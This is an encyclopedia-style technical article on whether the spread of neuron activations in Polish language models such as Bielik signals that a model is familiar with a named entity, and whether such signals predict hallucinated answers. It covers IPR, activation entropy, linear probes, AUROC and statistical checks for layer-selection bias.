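# Activation dispersion, entity familiarity and factual reliability in language models

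## What are activation dispersion, entity familiarity and factual reliability?

Activation dispersion measures how widely activity spreads across a language model's neurons while the model processes a question. It might help predict, before the model starts writing, whether the answer will be made up. This involves two separate questions: whether the model is familiar with the person or thing it is asked about, and whether its answer is true. For example, Roman Lewandowicz is an invented athlete whom no text describes, so any biography a model writes for him is false. Robert Lewandowski is one of the most famous footballers alive, and his name appears many times in Polish training text, but a model may still credit him with a world championship he never won. A signal that shows Lewandowicz is unfamiliar to the model would be useful, but it would not catch the false claim about Lewandowski.

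The pair of names comes from a July 2026 study of Bielik, a family of Polish language models, by Grzegorz Brzezinka of Prosit AS. He measured the spread of activity in four Bielik models and concluded that it tracks whether the name is familiar, not whether the answer is right. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up from the same month, extended the measurements to twelve models from four families: Bielik, PLLuM (existing models that received further training on Polish text), Google's Gemma-4 and Alibaba's Qwen3. The direct evidence on this topic consists of these two preprints. They are not independent, since they share an author, and the follow-up reuses the earlier method and includes the same four Bielik models. Both deal with Polish people and places, mostly through questions in Polish.

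### One question on its way through a model

Brzezinka used the question *Kim jest Robert Lewandowski? Odpowiedz jednym zdaniem.* ("Who is Robert Lewandowski? Answer in one sentence.") The model first splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word such as *jest* is usually one token, while a long surname tends to be split into several.

The model then gives each token a list of numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its own numbers to those in the list, and the running total at a given token is called the residual stream. The "12B" in Gemma-4-12B refers to the model's roughly 12 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its residual stream is 3,840 numbers wide and passes through 48 layers.

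Each layer has an attention part and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the word after a name can depend on the name. The MLP works on one token at a time. Each of its thousands of neurons computes a single number, called its activation, from the residual stream, and the MLP adds a weighted combination of these activations back into the stream. A layer therefore produces one list of neuron activations at each token. Dispersion is low when a few neurons in that list account for most of the activity, and it rises as more neurons share it.

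After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next token. The full computation from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass. To write an answer, the model picks a token, appends it and repeats the process, so a thirty-token answer takes about thirty passes. Brzezinka's measurements of dispersion all come from the pass that processes the question, before any of the answer exists. The measurement therefore takes little compute, but it cannot reflect anything the model writes afterward.

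The two natural places to take such a reading are the last token of the name and the prompt point, which is the last token of the whole question. Here the prompt point comes several words after the name because of the instruction to answer in one sentence. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) give a reason to expect a signal at both. They traced how Google's Gemma 2 models fill in facts about players, films, cities and songs. Early attention heads (the separate units that make up a layer's attention part) gather the pieces of the name into its last token, and later heads extract facts from there and move them to the final token of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues took their own readings at the name.

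Brzezinka chose the prompt point for his headline numbers, although familiar and unfamiliar names were slightly further apart at the name itself. He was concerned that at the last token of a name, a rare spelling can produce odd activations merely because it is rare, whatever facts the model holds. At the prompt point, every question about a person ends in the same words, so the measured token is identical for Lewandowski and Lewandowicz, and any difference between the two readings must have come from earlier tokens through attention. Attention can carry traces of spelling too, so the prompt point reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

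### Familiarity, reliability and the ways they combine

In this literature, an entity is anything with a proper name, such as an athlete, a city or a song. Entity familiarity is the degree to which a model's internal state indicates that a name appeared in its training data. Saying that a model "recognises" a name is shorthand for this and does not imply awareness.

Outsiders can rarely count how often a name occurred in a model's training text, so researchers use proxies. The Bielik study covered athletes, cities, writers and musicians, with 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented names in each category. The follow-up sorted 1,200 real names by their page views on Polish Wikipedia and added 240 invented names. Neither proxy measures knowledge because, as Brzezinka concedes, a model can register that an entity exists without holding any usable facts about it.

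Factual reliability is how often the model's answers about an entity are correct. One answer is not enough to measure this, so Brzezinka had each model answer the same question five times and used another language model to grade the answers. The result depends on the question and how strict the grading is. For example, "a Polish footballer" is an easy correct answer to the question about Lewandowski, but each further detail the model adds could be wrong.

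Not all studies separate familiarity from reliability. Ferrando and colleagues counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if the model got all of them wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. This was a sensible way to get two clearly different groups, but it makes some reliability part of the definition of "known". A famous person about whom the model got everything wrong would count as unknown. Labels based on fame don't assume a relation between familiarity and reliability, so researchers can use them to test how the two are related.

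These wrong answers are called hallucinations, a word that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses for plausible falsehoods that a model states with too much confidence. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew, and got three different dates, none in the right season. They attribute hallucination partly to how developers grade models. If a right answer earns a point and "I don't know" earns nothing, guessing is the better policy. Some hallucinations contradict the prompt, such as a miscount of the letters in a word the user has typed. A false biography has to be checked against outside sources, because nothing in the prompt shows that it is false.

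If each name is either recognised or not, and each answer either right or wrong, there are four combinations.

| | The answer is right | The answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The name is recognised** | Robert Lewandowski is a Polish footballer. | Robert Lewandowski is a world champion. |
| **The name is not recognised** | An obscure Polish footballer is Polish, which the model guessed from the surname. | Roman Lewandowicz is an Olympic medallist. |

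The world championship is only an illustration, but the Bielik study found a real example of a false detail about a famous person. Its 4.5-billion-parameter model credited Ewa Swoboda, a sprinter on the list of famous athletes, with a European indoor title in 2018, when there were no European indoor championships. A detector that responds to unfamiliar names would have no basis for flagging this error, and readers have little reason to suspect it because the rest of such an answer may well be true.

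A model can guess the right answer about a name it doesn't recognise, and how often it does so depends heavily on the question. As Kalai and colleagues point out, there are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so a blind guess at a birthday almost always fails, while guessing that someone with a Polish surname is Polish almost always succeeds. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that the model recognised the name. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that such guesses may have put some of their entities in the wrong group.

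The table also assumes that the model answers. It may instead abstain, which means declining for lack of knowledge rather than refusing on safety grounds. Gemma 2, for example, declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who does not exist. A grader who counts an abstention as either a correct or a false biography distorts the measure of reliability.

### Linear probes and AUROC

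Dispersion is one way to get a familiarity score from a model. The usual alternative is a probe, a small separate classifier that researchers attach to a model without changing its parameters. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), a thesis that uses probes to detect hallucinations, compares the probes to thermometers because they take a reading at some point inside the network without disturbing the computation.

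A linear probe is the simplest kind of probe. It multiplies each number in the residual stream by a weight and adds up the products to get a score. To build one for familiarity, researchers collect the residual stream for many famous and many invented names, label each name, and fit the weights that best separate the two groups. They have to test the probe on names that weren't used in the fitting, since it might have memorised those. Dispersion needs no such fitting, because a fixed formula turns the neuron activations into a score, though Brzezinka did use labelled names to pick the layer at which to apply it. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but a probe alone can't show whether the model uses it.

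To compare such different kinds of scores, researchers mostly use AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen member of one group gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of the other, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Suppose three famous names get familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three invented names get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of one famous and one invented name. The famous name scores higher in all but one of them (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

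The same scores can also be tested against correctness. If the model answers correctly about the famous name with a score of 0.7 and wrongly about the two with 0.9 and 0.4, there are two pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in one pair and the lower score in the other, so the AUROC is 0.5. The score therefore separates famous names from invented ones quite well but does not separate right answers from wrong ones at all. An AUROC is hard to interpret unless one knows which two groups it compares.

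Familiar names score high on some measures and low on others, and an AUROC of 0.11 is as informative as 0.89 once the score is reversed. Brzezinka therefore often reports separability, which is the larger of AUROC and 1 minus AUROC. Separability cannot fall below 0.5, so chance fluctuations in a small sample push it upwards, and a value slightly above 0.5 is not evidence of real separation.

### Compact and smeared activity

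The Bielik study was based on the conjecture that a model's internal activity is more concentrated when it recalls a fact than when it invents one. When a model retrieves a stored fact, a few specialised neurons should account for most of the activity. When it confabulates, producing a fluent answer without stored knowledge to support it, no neuron is specially suited to the task, so the activity should spread across many.

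Stated this way, the conjecture conflates two things that the table separates. Compact activity might mean that the model has found a familiar name, or that it has found the particular fact the answer needs. The two readings make the same prediction for Lewandowicz, because there is neither a familiar name nor a fact to find. Their predictions differ for Lewandowski and his world championship, because the name is familiar but the fact does not exist.

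The idea of compact and smeared states comes from physics. An electron in a solid behaves as a wave, which can extend through the whole material or stay confined to a small region. In 1958 P. W. Anderson showed that enough disorder in the material can confine the wave. The standard measure of this confinement is the inverse participation ratio, which Brzezinka applied to neurons.

The analogy is loose. The neurons of a layer have no positions, so "confined" can only mean "few", not "close together". In Anderson's case disorder produces the compact state, whereas the conjecture associates compactness with orderly recall. Only the way of measuring concentration carries over. The physics gives no reason to expect facts to be compact, so any such reason has to come from evidence about language models.

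*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona et al., 2026) reports "entity cells", single neurons through which one can influence what a model produces about a particular entity. *From Noise to Narrative* (2025) finds that less coherent input activates more of a model's internal concepts, especially in the middle layers, and that the pattern of those concepts helps to predict hallucinated output. This resembles smearing, but the study examined concepts, whereas Brzezinka examines raw neurons.
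Also, a grammatical question containing an invented surname is not an incoherent input.

The entity cells are the closer match, but one influential neuron among thousands need not change the spread of a whole layer. Yona also found such cells only for some entities, more often for popular ones. That would link compactness to how famous a name is, without showing whether the answer is true.

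## How is the spread of activations measured?

Brzezinka uses two measures of spread. Both start from the same list of numbers, the activations of all the neurons in one layer at one token. If a₁, a₂ and so on stand for those activations, each neuron's share of the layer's activity is

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σⱼ aⱼ²

This is the neuron's squared activation divided by the sum of all the squares. Squaring removes minus signs, and the division makes the shares add up to 1. The inverse participation ratio (IPR) and the activation entropy (S) are then

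IPR = Σᵢ pᵢ²

S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

The IPR is high when a few neurons carry most of the activity, and S is high when many neurons share it. If the conjecture about compact recall is right, familiar names should produce activations with a high IPR and a low S.

The reciprocal, 1/IPR, is easier to interpret than the IPR itself. If n neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, each active neuron has a share of 1/n, so the IPR is 1/n and 1/IPR is n. For this reason, 1/IPR serves as the effective number of active neurons, even when the activity is uneven.

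### A layer with four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons with activations 3, 1, 1 and 1. Their squares are 9, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 12, so the first neuron has a share of 0.75 and each of the others has about 0.083. The IPR is the sum of the squared shares, 0.75² + 3 × 0.083², or about 0.583. Entropy is measured in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

| Activations | Shares | IPR | Effective neurons (1/IPR) | S (nats) |
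|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75, 0.083, 0.083, 0.083 | 0.583 | 1.7 | 0.84 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.25 each | 0.25 | 4 | 1.39 |
| 30, 10, 10, 10 | 0.75, 0.083, 0.083, 0.083 | 0.583 | 1.7 | 0.84 |

The last row is the first one multiplied by ten. Each square and the sum of the squares grow a hundredfold, so the shares stay the same. Neither measure therefore depends on how strongly the layer responds overall. If every neuron responded half as strongly to an invented name as to a famous one, each measure would have the same value for both names.

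The two measures can also rank two layers differently by concentration. For example, one layer might have a single neuron with half the activity and a thousand others that split the rest equally, while a second layer has ten neurons that split all the activity equally. The first layer is more concentrated by IPR, with about 4 effective neurons against 10, but the second is more concentrated by entropy, with 2.3 nats against 4.1. The IPR depends mostly on the largest shares, while entropy also gives weight to a long tail of weakly active neurons.

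Brzezinka computed both measures at every layer and reported the best result, which came from entropy in three of the Bielik models and from the IPR in the 11-billion-parameter one. He reported it as separability, which is equally high whether famous names produce more or less concentrated activity than invented ones. These results therefore show that the spread differs between famous and invented names, but they don't by themselves show that activity is more concentrated for famous names.

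### Why the choice of neurons matters

Physicists use the same pair of formulas for quantum states. *Strength functions, entropies and duality in weakly to strongly interacting fermionic systems* describes 1/IPR as the number of basic components needed to build a typical state, and notes that both measures depend on which components one chooses as basic.

The same is true of neurons. The activations 1, 1, 1, 1 are as spread out as four numbers can be, but a suitable rotation of the coordinate axes turns the same vector into 2, 0, 0, 0, which is as concentrated as possible. The rotation loses no information, so a linear probe refitted to the rotated numbers would work just as well, but the effective number of neurons falls from four to one.

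Individual neurons are a reasonable choice of axes because the model applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. But a model may store a fact as a pattern across a thousand neurons. Activations would then be spread out even when the model recalled the fact perfectly, so a high spread is not by itself a sign that recall failed.

The Bielik study calls S "spectral entropy", which may cause confusion because that name usually refers to the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues, which describe how strongly the matrix stretches space along its main directions. *A Tensor Network Framework for Interpretable Graph Analysis of Brain Networks* (2026), for example, applies the formula to the eigenvalues of a matrix of connections between brain regions, where a low value means that a few patterns dominate the network. Brzezinka applies the formula directly to activations.

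### Which activations go into the formulas?

Each neuron in Bielik computes two numbers, not one as described so far, and multiplies them together. The documentation of candle-mi, a software library for studying the internals of language models, gives the formula for this type of MLP as down(act(gate(x)) * up(x)), where x is the input from the residual stream. The gate and up steps each produce one number per neuron, and the function act is applied to the gate number before the multiplication. The down step then converts the products into numbers that the layer can add to the residual stream.

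The activation function here is SiLU. *Chapter 8 · MLP block*, a tutorial on the same architecture, describes it as a soft gate that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and suppresses negative ones. A neuron with a strongly negative gate number contributes almost nothing, whatever its up number is.

Brzezinka calls the vector he recorded "post-SwiGLU", which suggests that he recorded the products, since SwiGLU is the name of the whole gated arrangement. But he also says that he recorded it by attaching a hook, a piece of code that copies a component's output during the forward pass, to the component named act_fn. In this architecture, act_fn performs only the SiLU step. Microsoft's *MistralMLP.cs*, a version of the MLP from the Mistral models that Bielik resembles, declares act_fn separately from the gate, up and down projections. A hook on act_fn would copy act(gate(x)), before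 the multiplication by up(x). Unless the released code departs from this description, the published measurements show the spread of the gate values, not of the neurons' outputs.

The spread of the gate values can differ greatly from the spread of their products with the up values. If the gate values are 3, 1, 1, 1 and the up values are 1, 3, 3, 3, the products are 3, 3, 3, 3. The effective number of neurons is 1.7 for the gate values and 4 for the products.

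This weakens the explanation for why the measure separates famous names from invented ones, but not the finding that it does, since a score can separate two groups whatever it measures. Showing that a few neurons contribute most when a model recalls a fact would require measuring the products or, better, the size of what each neuron adds to the residual stream. The Bielik study does not compare the gate values with the products, and Brzezinka uses the "post-SwiGLU" label again in the follow-up.

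### Clipping the largest activations

Some activations are so large that they would dominate the results of the formulas. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that a handful of values in the residual stream can be many thousands of times larger than the rest, and that these values stay largely the same regardless of the input.

One such outlier among the neurons would ruin the measurement. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, of which 9,999 have an activation of 1 and one has an activation of 1,000. The outlier's share is 0.99 and the effective number of neurons is 1.02. The activations of the other 9,999 could change considerably from one name to the next with hardly any effect on the score.

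Brzezinka therefore clipped the activations before computing the shares, lowering every value above the layer's 99th percentile to that percentile, which statisticians call winsorizing. In a layer of 10,000 neurons, this gives about a hundred of the most active ones the same value.

Clipping ties the hundred most active neurons at the same value, so the effective number of neurons can't fall below about a hundred, however concentrated the original activity was. "Compact" in these results therefore means something like hundreds of neurons instead of thousands. Clipping also reduces a single very active neuron to the level of the hundredth most active, so the entity cells that Yona found, single neurons tied to particular entities, would barely affect the measure even if they responded very strongly.

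The choice of the 99th percentile is somewhat arbitrary, so Brzezinka tested three alternatives on the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters). The figures are AUROCs for separating famous from invented athletes at the best-performing layer.

| Clipping point | Activation entropy | IPR |
|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 0.910 | 0.899 |
| 99th percentile (the published setting) | 0.944 | 0.933 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.890 | 0.836 |
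| No clipping | 0.905 | 0.889 |

The signal is strong at all four settings, but Brzezinka points out that the published one is the most favourable. Without clipping, the scores are only about 0.04 lower, so outliers affected them less than the example above might suggest.

Individual layers are much less stable. The published entropy result for this model, 0.946, comes from layer 22. When Brzezinka clipped at the 95th percentile instead, the AUROC at that layer was 0.509, which is no better than guessing. It was 0.782 at the 99.9th percentile and 0.731 without clipping. The best layer changed each time, and reselecting it kept the figures in the table high. Anyone using dispersion as a detector would have to choose the clipping point and the layer together, using names with known labels. Brzezinka ran this test only on the smallest model, so it is unclear whether the larger ones are equally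 sensitive.

### Other measures from the same forward pass

Brzezinka also tried four other measures that need only the pass over the question.

**Effective rank** measures the spread of the residual stream across all the tokens of the question instead of at one token. The vectors at these tokens, stacked together, form a matrix whose singular values indicate how much of its content lies along each of several independent directions. Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of those values, after scaling them to add up to 1. It is close to 1 if the vectors all point in nearly the same direction, and higher if they point in many.

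**Attention entropy** measures how widely an attention head spreads its attention. At the prompt point, each head divides a total weight of 1 among the tokens of the question. The entropy of those weights is low if the head concentrates on one or two tokens, such as the end of the name. Brzezinka averaged the entropy over the heads in each layer. A longer question allows a higher entropy because it has more tokens, so he also computed a version that corrects for length.

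**Logit-lens entropy** measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are at an intermediate layer. The logit lens computes these probabilities by applying the model's final step directly to that layer's residual stream, skipping the remaining layers. The entropy is low when a few tokens have most of the probability.

**First-token entropy** is the same quantity computed from the model's actual output. It measures how uncertain the model is about the first token of its answer. Brzezinka used it as a low-compute baseline to test whether the internal measures did better.

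The better of IPR and activation entropy scored between 0.946 and 0.984 in these models. The other measures separated famous from invented athletes as follows, again at the best layer when a measure could be taken at more than one.

| Bielik model | Effective rank | Attention entropy | Attention entropy, corrected for length | Logit-lens entropy | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.742 | 0.879 | 0.893 | 0.722 | 0.725 |
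| 4.5B | 0.942 | 0.991 | 0.923 | 0.937 | 0.718 |
| 7B | 0.673 | 0.839 | 0.874 | 0.983 | 0.681 |
| 11B | 0.692 | 0.932 | 0.925 | 0.977 | 0.830 |

Effective rank did well only in the 4.5B model. The other three scores are poor, given that picking the best of many layers produces a separability of around 0.65 even with random labels. They may be poor because most of the tokens in the question are the same for every athlete, so the name has only a limited influence on the whole matrix.

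Logit-lens entropy was weak in the smallest model and nearly perfect in the two largest. In the smallest, the best layer was the last one, where the logit lens reproduces the model's output, so its score was almost the same as that of first-token entropy. In the three larger models, the best layer was about 40% to 70% of the way through, so the intermediate predictions must have contained information about the name that the first-token baseline did not capture as well.

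First-token entropy is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it offers no choice of layer. The form of the question may also make it less informative, since an answer that opens by repeating the person's name has an easily predicted first token whether or not the person appeared in the model's training data.

In three of the four models, either attention entropy or logit-lens entropy scored higher than both IPR and activation entropy. Most of the margins are too small to mean much with 84 names, but the results suggest that concentrated neuron activity is not the only sign of a familiar name. Familiarity seems to affect many aspects of the computation, including where the model attends and how early its next-token prediction settles. IPR's success is therefore weak evidence for the idea that led Brzezinka to try it.

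### Dispersion across many texts

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) use "dispersion" for a different quantity in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*. Their "representation dispersion" measures how far apart a model places different texts. They ran each text through the model, took one vector from the final layer, and averaged the cosine distance over all pairs of vectors. Cosine distance is 0 if two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

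Li and colleagues compared dispersion with perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They drew 100,000 segments of 512 tokens at random, sorted them by perplexity and grouped them into bins. The bins with lower perplexity had more widely dispersed vectors. This pattern appeared in Llama, Phi, Mistral and Qwen models, and in encyclopedia articles, news and medical abstracts. In a small Llama model examined layer by layer, the pattern was missing in the early layers and grew stronger in the deeper ones.

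Li and colleagues tested whether better models push only unrelated texts apart. They collected 500 groups of 100 passages, with every passage in a group leading up to the same ten-word sequence. During training, the groups moved apart, and so did the passages within each group.

More dispersion goes with better predictions here, whereas the Bielik conjecture associates it with made-up answers. The two claims do not conflict, because dispersion here is the distance between the vectors of different texts, while the conjecture concerns how activity spreads within each vector. These quantities are independent. For example, the vectors 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 1, 0, 0 are each as concentrated as possible, yet the distance between them is 1. If both vectors are 1, 1, 1, 1 instead, each is as spread out as possible and the distance is 0.

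Li and colleagues also tested their measure against correct answers. They sorted multiple-choice questions by whether a model had answered them correctly, then assembled batches of 100 in which the share answered correctly ranged from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten. Average distance rose steadily with that share in several Llama models. This makes the measure useful for finding the parts of a dataset that a model often answers incorrectly, and Li and colleagues claim in their ICLR 2026 abstract that it can rank examples by difficulty.

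But the experiment scored batches, and a single question such as "Who is Robert Lewandowski?" has no average distance without other questions to compare it with. The result may also reflect what the questions were about. If a model's mistakes cluster in a few subjects, a batch of mistakes will contain similar questions, and their vectors will lie close together for that reason alone.

In a third result, Li and colleagues measured spread without running the model on any text. Using the vectors that a model stores for individual output tokens, they added the average distance among tokens important to a task, such as digits, to the average distance between those tokens and everyday words. This sum ranked nine Qwen models in exactly the order of their accuracy on a mathematics benchmark. It can help someone choose a model, but it is the same for every question the model receives.

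### Dispersion across a generated answer

Several hallucination detectors measure spread after the model has started writing. In *INSIDE* (2024), Chao Chen and colleagues had a model answer the same question several times and took one internal vector from each answer. They computed the covariance matrix of these vectors, a measure of how the vectors' components vary together, and averaged the logarithms of its eigenvalues. The resulting "EigenScore" is high when the answers differ in meaning. The reasoning is that a model will repeat a fact it has stored but give different answers when it is guessing.

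*LLM-Check* (2024), by Gaurang Sriramanan and colleagues, applies a similar calculation to the vectors at successive tokens of a single answer. This avoids the extra computation of repeated sampling, but it measures how much the internal states vary within one text rather than whether the model would give the same answer again.

The other two detectors also measure how activations change. *D²HScore* (2025), by Yue Ding and colleagues, combines the spread of an answer's tokens within each layer with "drift", or how much the vectors of important tokens change from one layer to the next. *EigenTrack* (2025), by Davide Ettori and colleagues, follows statistics of the activations' eigenvalues as the answer grows, and trains a small neural network to recognise the patterns that accompany hallucination.

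All four methods use the generated answers, which aren't available to a measurement at the prompt point. Suppose a model answers the question about Lewandowski five times and mentions a world championship in only two of the answers. Dispersion at the prompt point is the same for all five, so it can't distinguish those two from the rest. *LLM-Check*, *D²HScore* and *EigenTrack* score each answer separately and could in principle distinguish them. *INSIDE* gives one score for the whole set, which would reflect the disagreement but not identify the wrong answers. An answer-level method might therefore detect false claims about famous people even if prompt-point dispersion can't, and the failure of one approach is no evidence against the other.

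The same detector may work on one kind of answer but not on another. Brzezinka adapted *D²HScore* and *EigenTrack* for the follow-up, which used one-sentence answers. The drift part of *D²HScore* gave reversed results on these short answers. The description of *EigenTrack* does not specify all of its roughly 22 statistics, so he implemented 16. He also computed them over a shorter stretch of text. His *EigenTrack* results apply to this reconstruction, and the original might do better or worse.

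## Does the spread separate famous names from invented ones?

In the Bielik study, the spread separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. Brzezinka tested four models trained to follow instructions. Three have 1.5, 4.5 and 11 billion parameters. The fourth, Minitron-7B, is a compressed version of a larger model. Its developers removed parts of the larger model (pruning) and trained the rest to imitate the original's output (distillation).

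Each model received 504 questions, one for each famous, obscure or invented name in the four categories. The questions followed the pattern of the one about Lewandowski, except that those about cities began *Czym jest* ("What is") instead of *Kim jest* ("Who is"). Brzezinka checked that the invented names had plausible Polish forms and screened them against real people and places, partly with web searches. He concedes that a few may still match an obscure real person. The main comparison is between the 42 famous names and the 42 invented names in each category.

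These are the results for athletes at the prompt point, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. Each figure comes from the best layer for that measure.

| Bielik model | IPR | Activation entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.936 (0.877–0.981) | 0.946 (0.887–0.988) | 0.991 (0.974–1.000) |
| 4.5B | 0.984 (0.946–1.000) | 0.984 (0.952–1.000) | 1.000 (1.000–1.000) |
| Minitron-7B | 0.914 (0.844–0.968) | 0.957 (0.912–0.990) | 0.990 (0.973–1.000) |
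| 11B | 0.972 (0.939–0.994) | 0.896 (0.827–0.954) | 0.997 (0.989–1.000) |

A famous athlete can be paired with an invented one in 1,764 ways. Entropy in the smallest model puts about 95 of these pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 28 for the better measure in the 4.5B model and fewer still for the probe.

To get the confidence intervals, Brzezinka drew 42 famous and 42 invented names at random from the original lists, allowing repeats, and recalculated the score. He did this 10,000 times. The intervals show how much a score depends on which names happened to be on the list. For the 4.5B model, the probe's scores separate the original names perfectly, so they also separate every sample drawn from them. That interval has no width, even though another list might produce errors. Brzezinka advises against interpreting differences of less than about 0.05 between models, which rules out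 treating the peak at 4.5B as a trend.

The other three categories gave similar results. The table shows the better of IPR and entropy in each case.

| Bielik model | Athletes | Cities | Writers | Musicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.946 | 0.991 | 0.978 | 0.978 |
| 4.5B | 0.984 | 0.998 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Minitron-7B | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.984 |
| 11B | 0.972 | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.951 |

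The probe scored between 0.988 and 1.000 throughout. Cities were the easiest category for both methods.

Brzezinka also compared dispersion with semantic entropy, a measure of how much several answers to one question differ in meaning. He had each model answer every question about an athlete five times, and another language model grouped the answers by meaning. Semantic entropy is higher when there are more groups. Its scores for separating famous from invented athletes were only 0.711 to 0.832, even though it required five generated answers per question and dispersion required none. Five answers is few for this method, so more might have improved its scores.

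### Why the best layer looks too good

Each of these dispersion scores is the best of many, because Brzezinka searched every layer with both measures. The 4.5B model has more than 50 layers, so its score is the best of over a hundred. If none of those scores had anything to do with fame, each would still have about a one in twenty chance of reaching a separability of 0.62 with 84 names. About five in a hundred would reach it on average, and the best of them would look like a modest signal.

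*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this circular analysis, or double dipping, because researchers use the same data to choose what to test and then to test it. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured how misleading this can be. They generated at least a thousand datasets of 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes with no real difference between them. For each dataset, they tried many settings of a classifier and kept the one with the lowest error in cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the classifier on most of the samples and tests it on the rest.

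No classifier can get below 50% error on such data in the long run. But after choosing the best setting, Varma and Simon got an apparent error below 30% in 38% of the datasets with a support vector machine and in 18.5% with a shrunken centroids classifier. The classifiers were never trained on the samples used to test them, but the error estimates were biased because Varma and Simon had picked the setting that did best on those same samples. Brzezinka's result for his probe has the same weakness, since he cross-validated it at every layer and reported the best layer.

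### Shuffled labels and held-out halves

Brzezinka dealt with this in two ways. The first was a permutation test, which measures how high the best score gets when there is nothing to find:

1. Shuffle the labels "famous" and "invented" among the 84 names, so that they no longer carry any information.
2. Calculate the separability of IPR and entropy at every layer, using the shuffled labels.
3. Keep only the highest result, just as in the real analysis.
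4. Repeat this 10,000 times and find the value that only 5% of the results exceed.

A real result has to exceed that value, which is much higher than 0.5 because the test repeats the search for the best layer after each shuffle. Brzezinka used 1,000 shuffles for the probe, which has to be refitted at every layer each time.

The permutation test can show that a score is not just luck, but it doesn't show how much the search inflated it. To estimate that, Brzezinka split the names at random into two halves, chose the best layer and measure on one half, and scored that choice on the other half. He repeated this with 200 random splits and averaged the results.

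| Bielik model | Dispersion: floor | Dispersion: best layer | Dispersion: held-out half | Probe: floor | Probe: best layer | Probe: held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.701 | 0.946 | 0.928 | 0.726 | 0.991 | 0.977 |
| 4.5B | 0.713 | 0.984 | 0.968 | 0.742 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Minitron-7B | 0.705 | 0.957 | 0.940 | 0.721 | 0.990 | 0.977 |
| 11B | 0.709 | 0.972 | 0.970 | 0.730 | 0.997 | 0.991 |

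In every model, the real score was higher than the score from any of the shuffles. On held-out names, dispersion's score fell by less than 0.02 in every model. Searching for the best layer therefore explains very little of the result.

A floor of around 0.7 is plausible for this kind of search. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) ran a similar permutation test on a score for separating true statements from false ones, using 45 pairs of statements and 29 layers of a small Qwen model. With shuffled labels, the best layer's score averaged 0.588 and its 95th percentile was 0.664, while the real score was 0.938. Brzezinka's floors are probably higher because he also chose between two measures and counted a reversed score as a success.

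Neither check covers every choice Brzezinka made. He kept the clipping point at the favourable 99th percentile throughout. The held-out names also came from the same list as the others, so they would share any flaw in it. For example, if the invented names were recognisable by their spelling, a score that responded only to spelling would pass both checks.

### Which measure and which layer?

The held-out scores are high because Brzezinka could choose a new layer and measure for each model. No single choice works well for every model. Entropy did at least as well as IPR in the three smaller models, but in the 11B model it scored 0.836 on held-out names, against 0.972 for IPR. Someone who chose entropy after testing the smaller models would have had a noticeably worse detector for the largest one.

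The best layer also differed between models. For IPR it was layer 22 in the smallest model, then 50, 17 and 35 in the larger ones. Because the models differ in depth, Brzezinka expressed each layer's position as a fraction of the network's depth. He then looked for positions where a measure reached at least 90% of its maximum in all four models. Entropy did so from 48% to 77% of the way through the network, while IPR had no such range.

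Even within the useful part of a network, the spread may separate the names well at one layer and hardly at all at the next. The probe's score, by contrast, rises sharply early on and stays close to its maximum from about a fifth of the way through.

This difference probably has to do with where the two methods measure. The probe reads the residual stream, where information added by an early layer can remain available to all later ones. Dispersion depends on the activations within a single layer, which the model computes afresh each time. A layer can therefore receive information about familiarity without any change in its dispersion.

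The best layer also varied between categories, by up to 45% of the network's depth in the 11B model, where the variation was largest. Brzezinka picked the best layer and measure separately for each category, so the table of results for the four categories shows only that some layer works for each category, not that a layer chosen on athletes would work for cities.

### Does a probe for athletes work on cities?

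Brzezinka did test this kind of transfer with the probe, fitting it to the famous and invented names in one category and applying it to another without refitting. Averaged over all pairs of different categories, the AUROC was 0.987 in the 1.5B model, 0.959 in the 4.5B model, 0.919 in Minitron-7B and 0.931 in the 11B model. For transfer between athletes, writers and musicians, it was 0.985 to 0.998. A probe that had learned only the typical features of famous athletes' names should not do this well on writers.

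The low scores all involved cities. A probe fitted to cities scored 0.637 on athletes in Minitron-7B and 0.652 on musicians in the 11B model. Cities were the only category of places, but their question was also worded differently, with *Czym jest* ("what is") instead of *Kim jest* ("who is"). Either difference could have caused the low scores.

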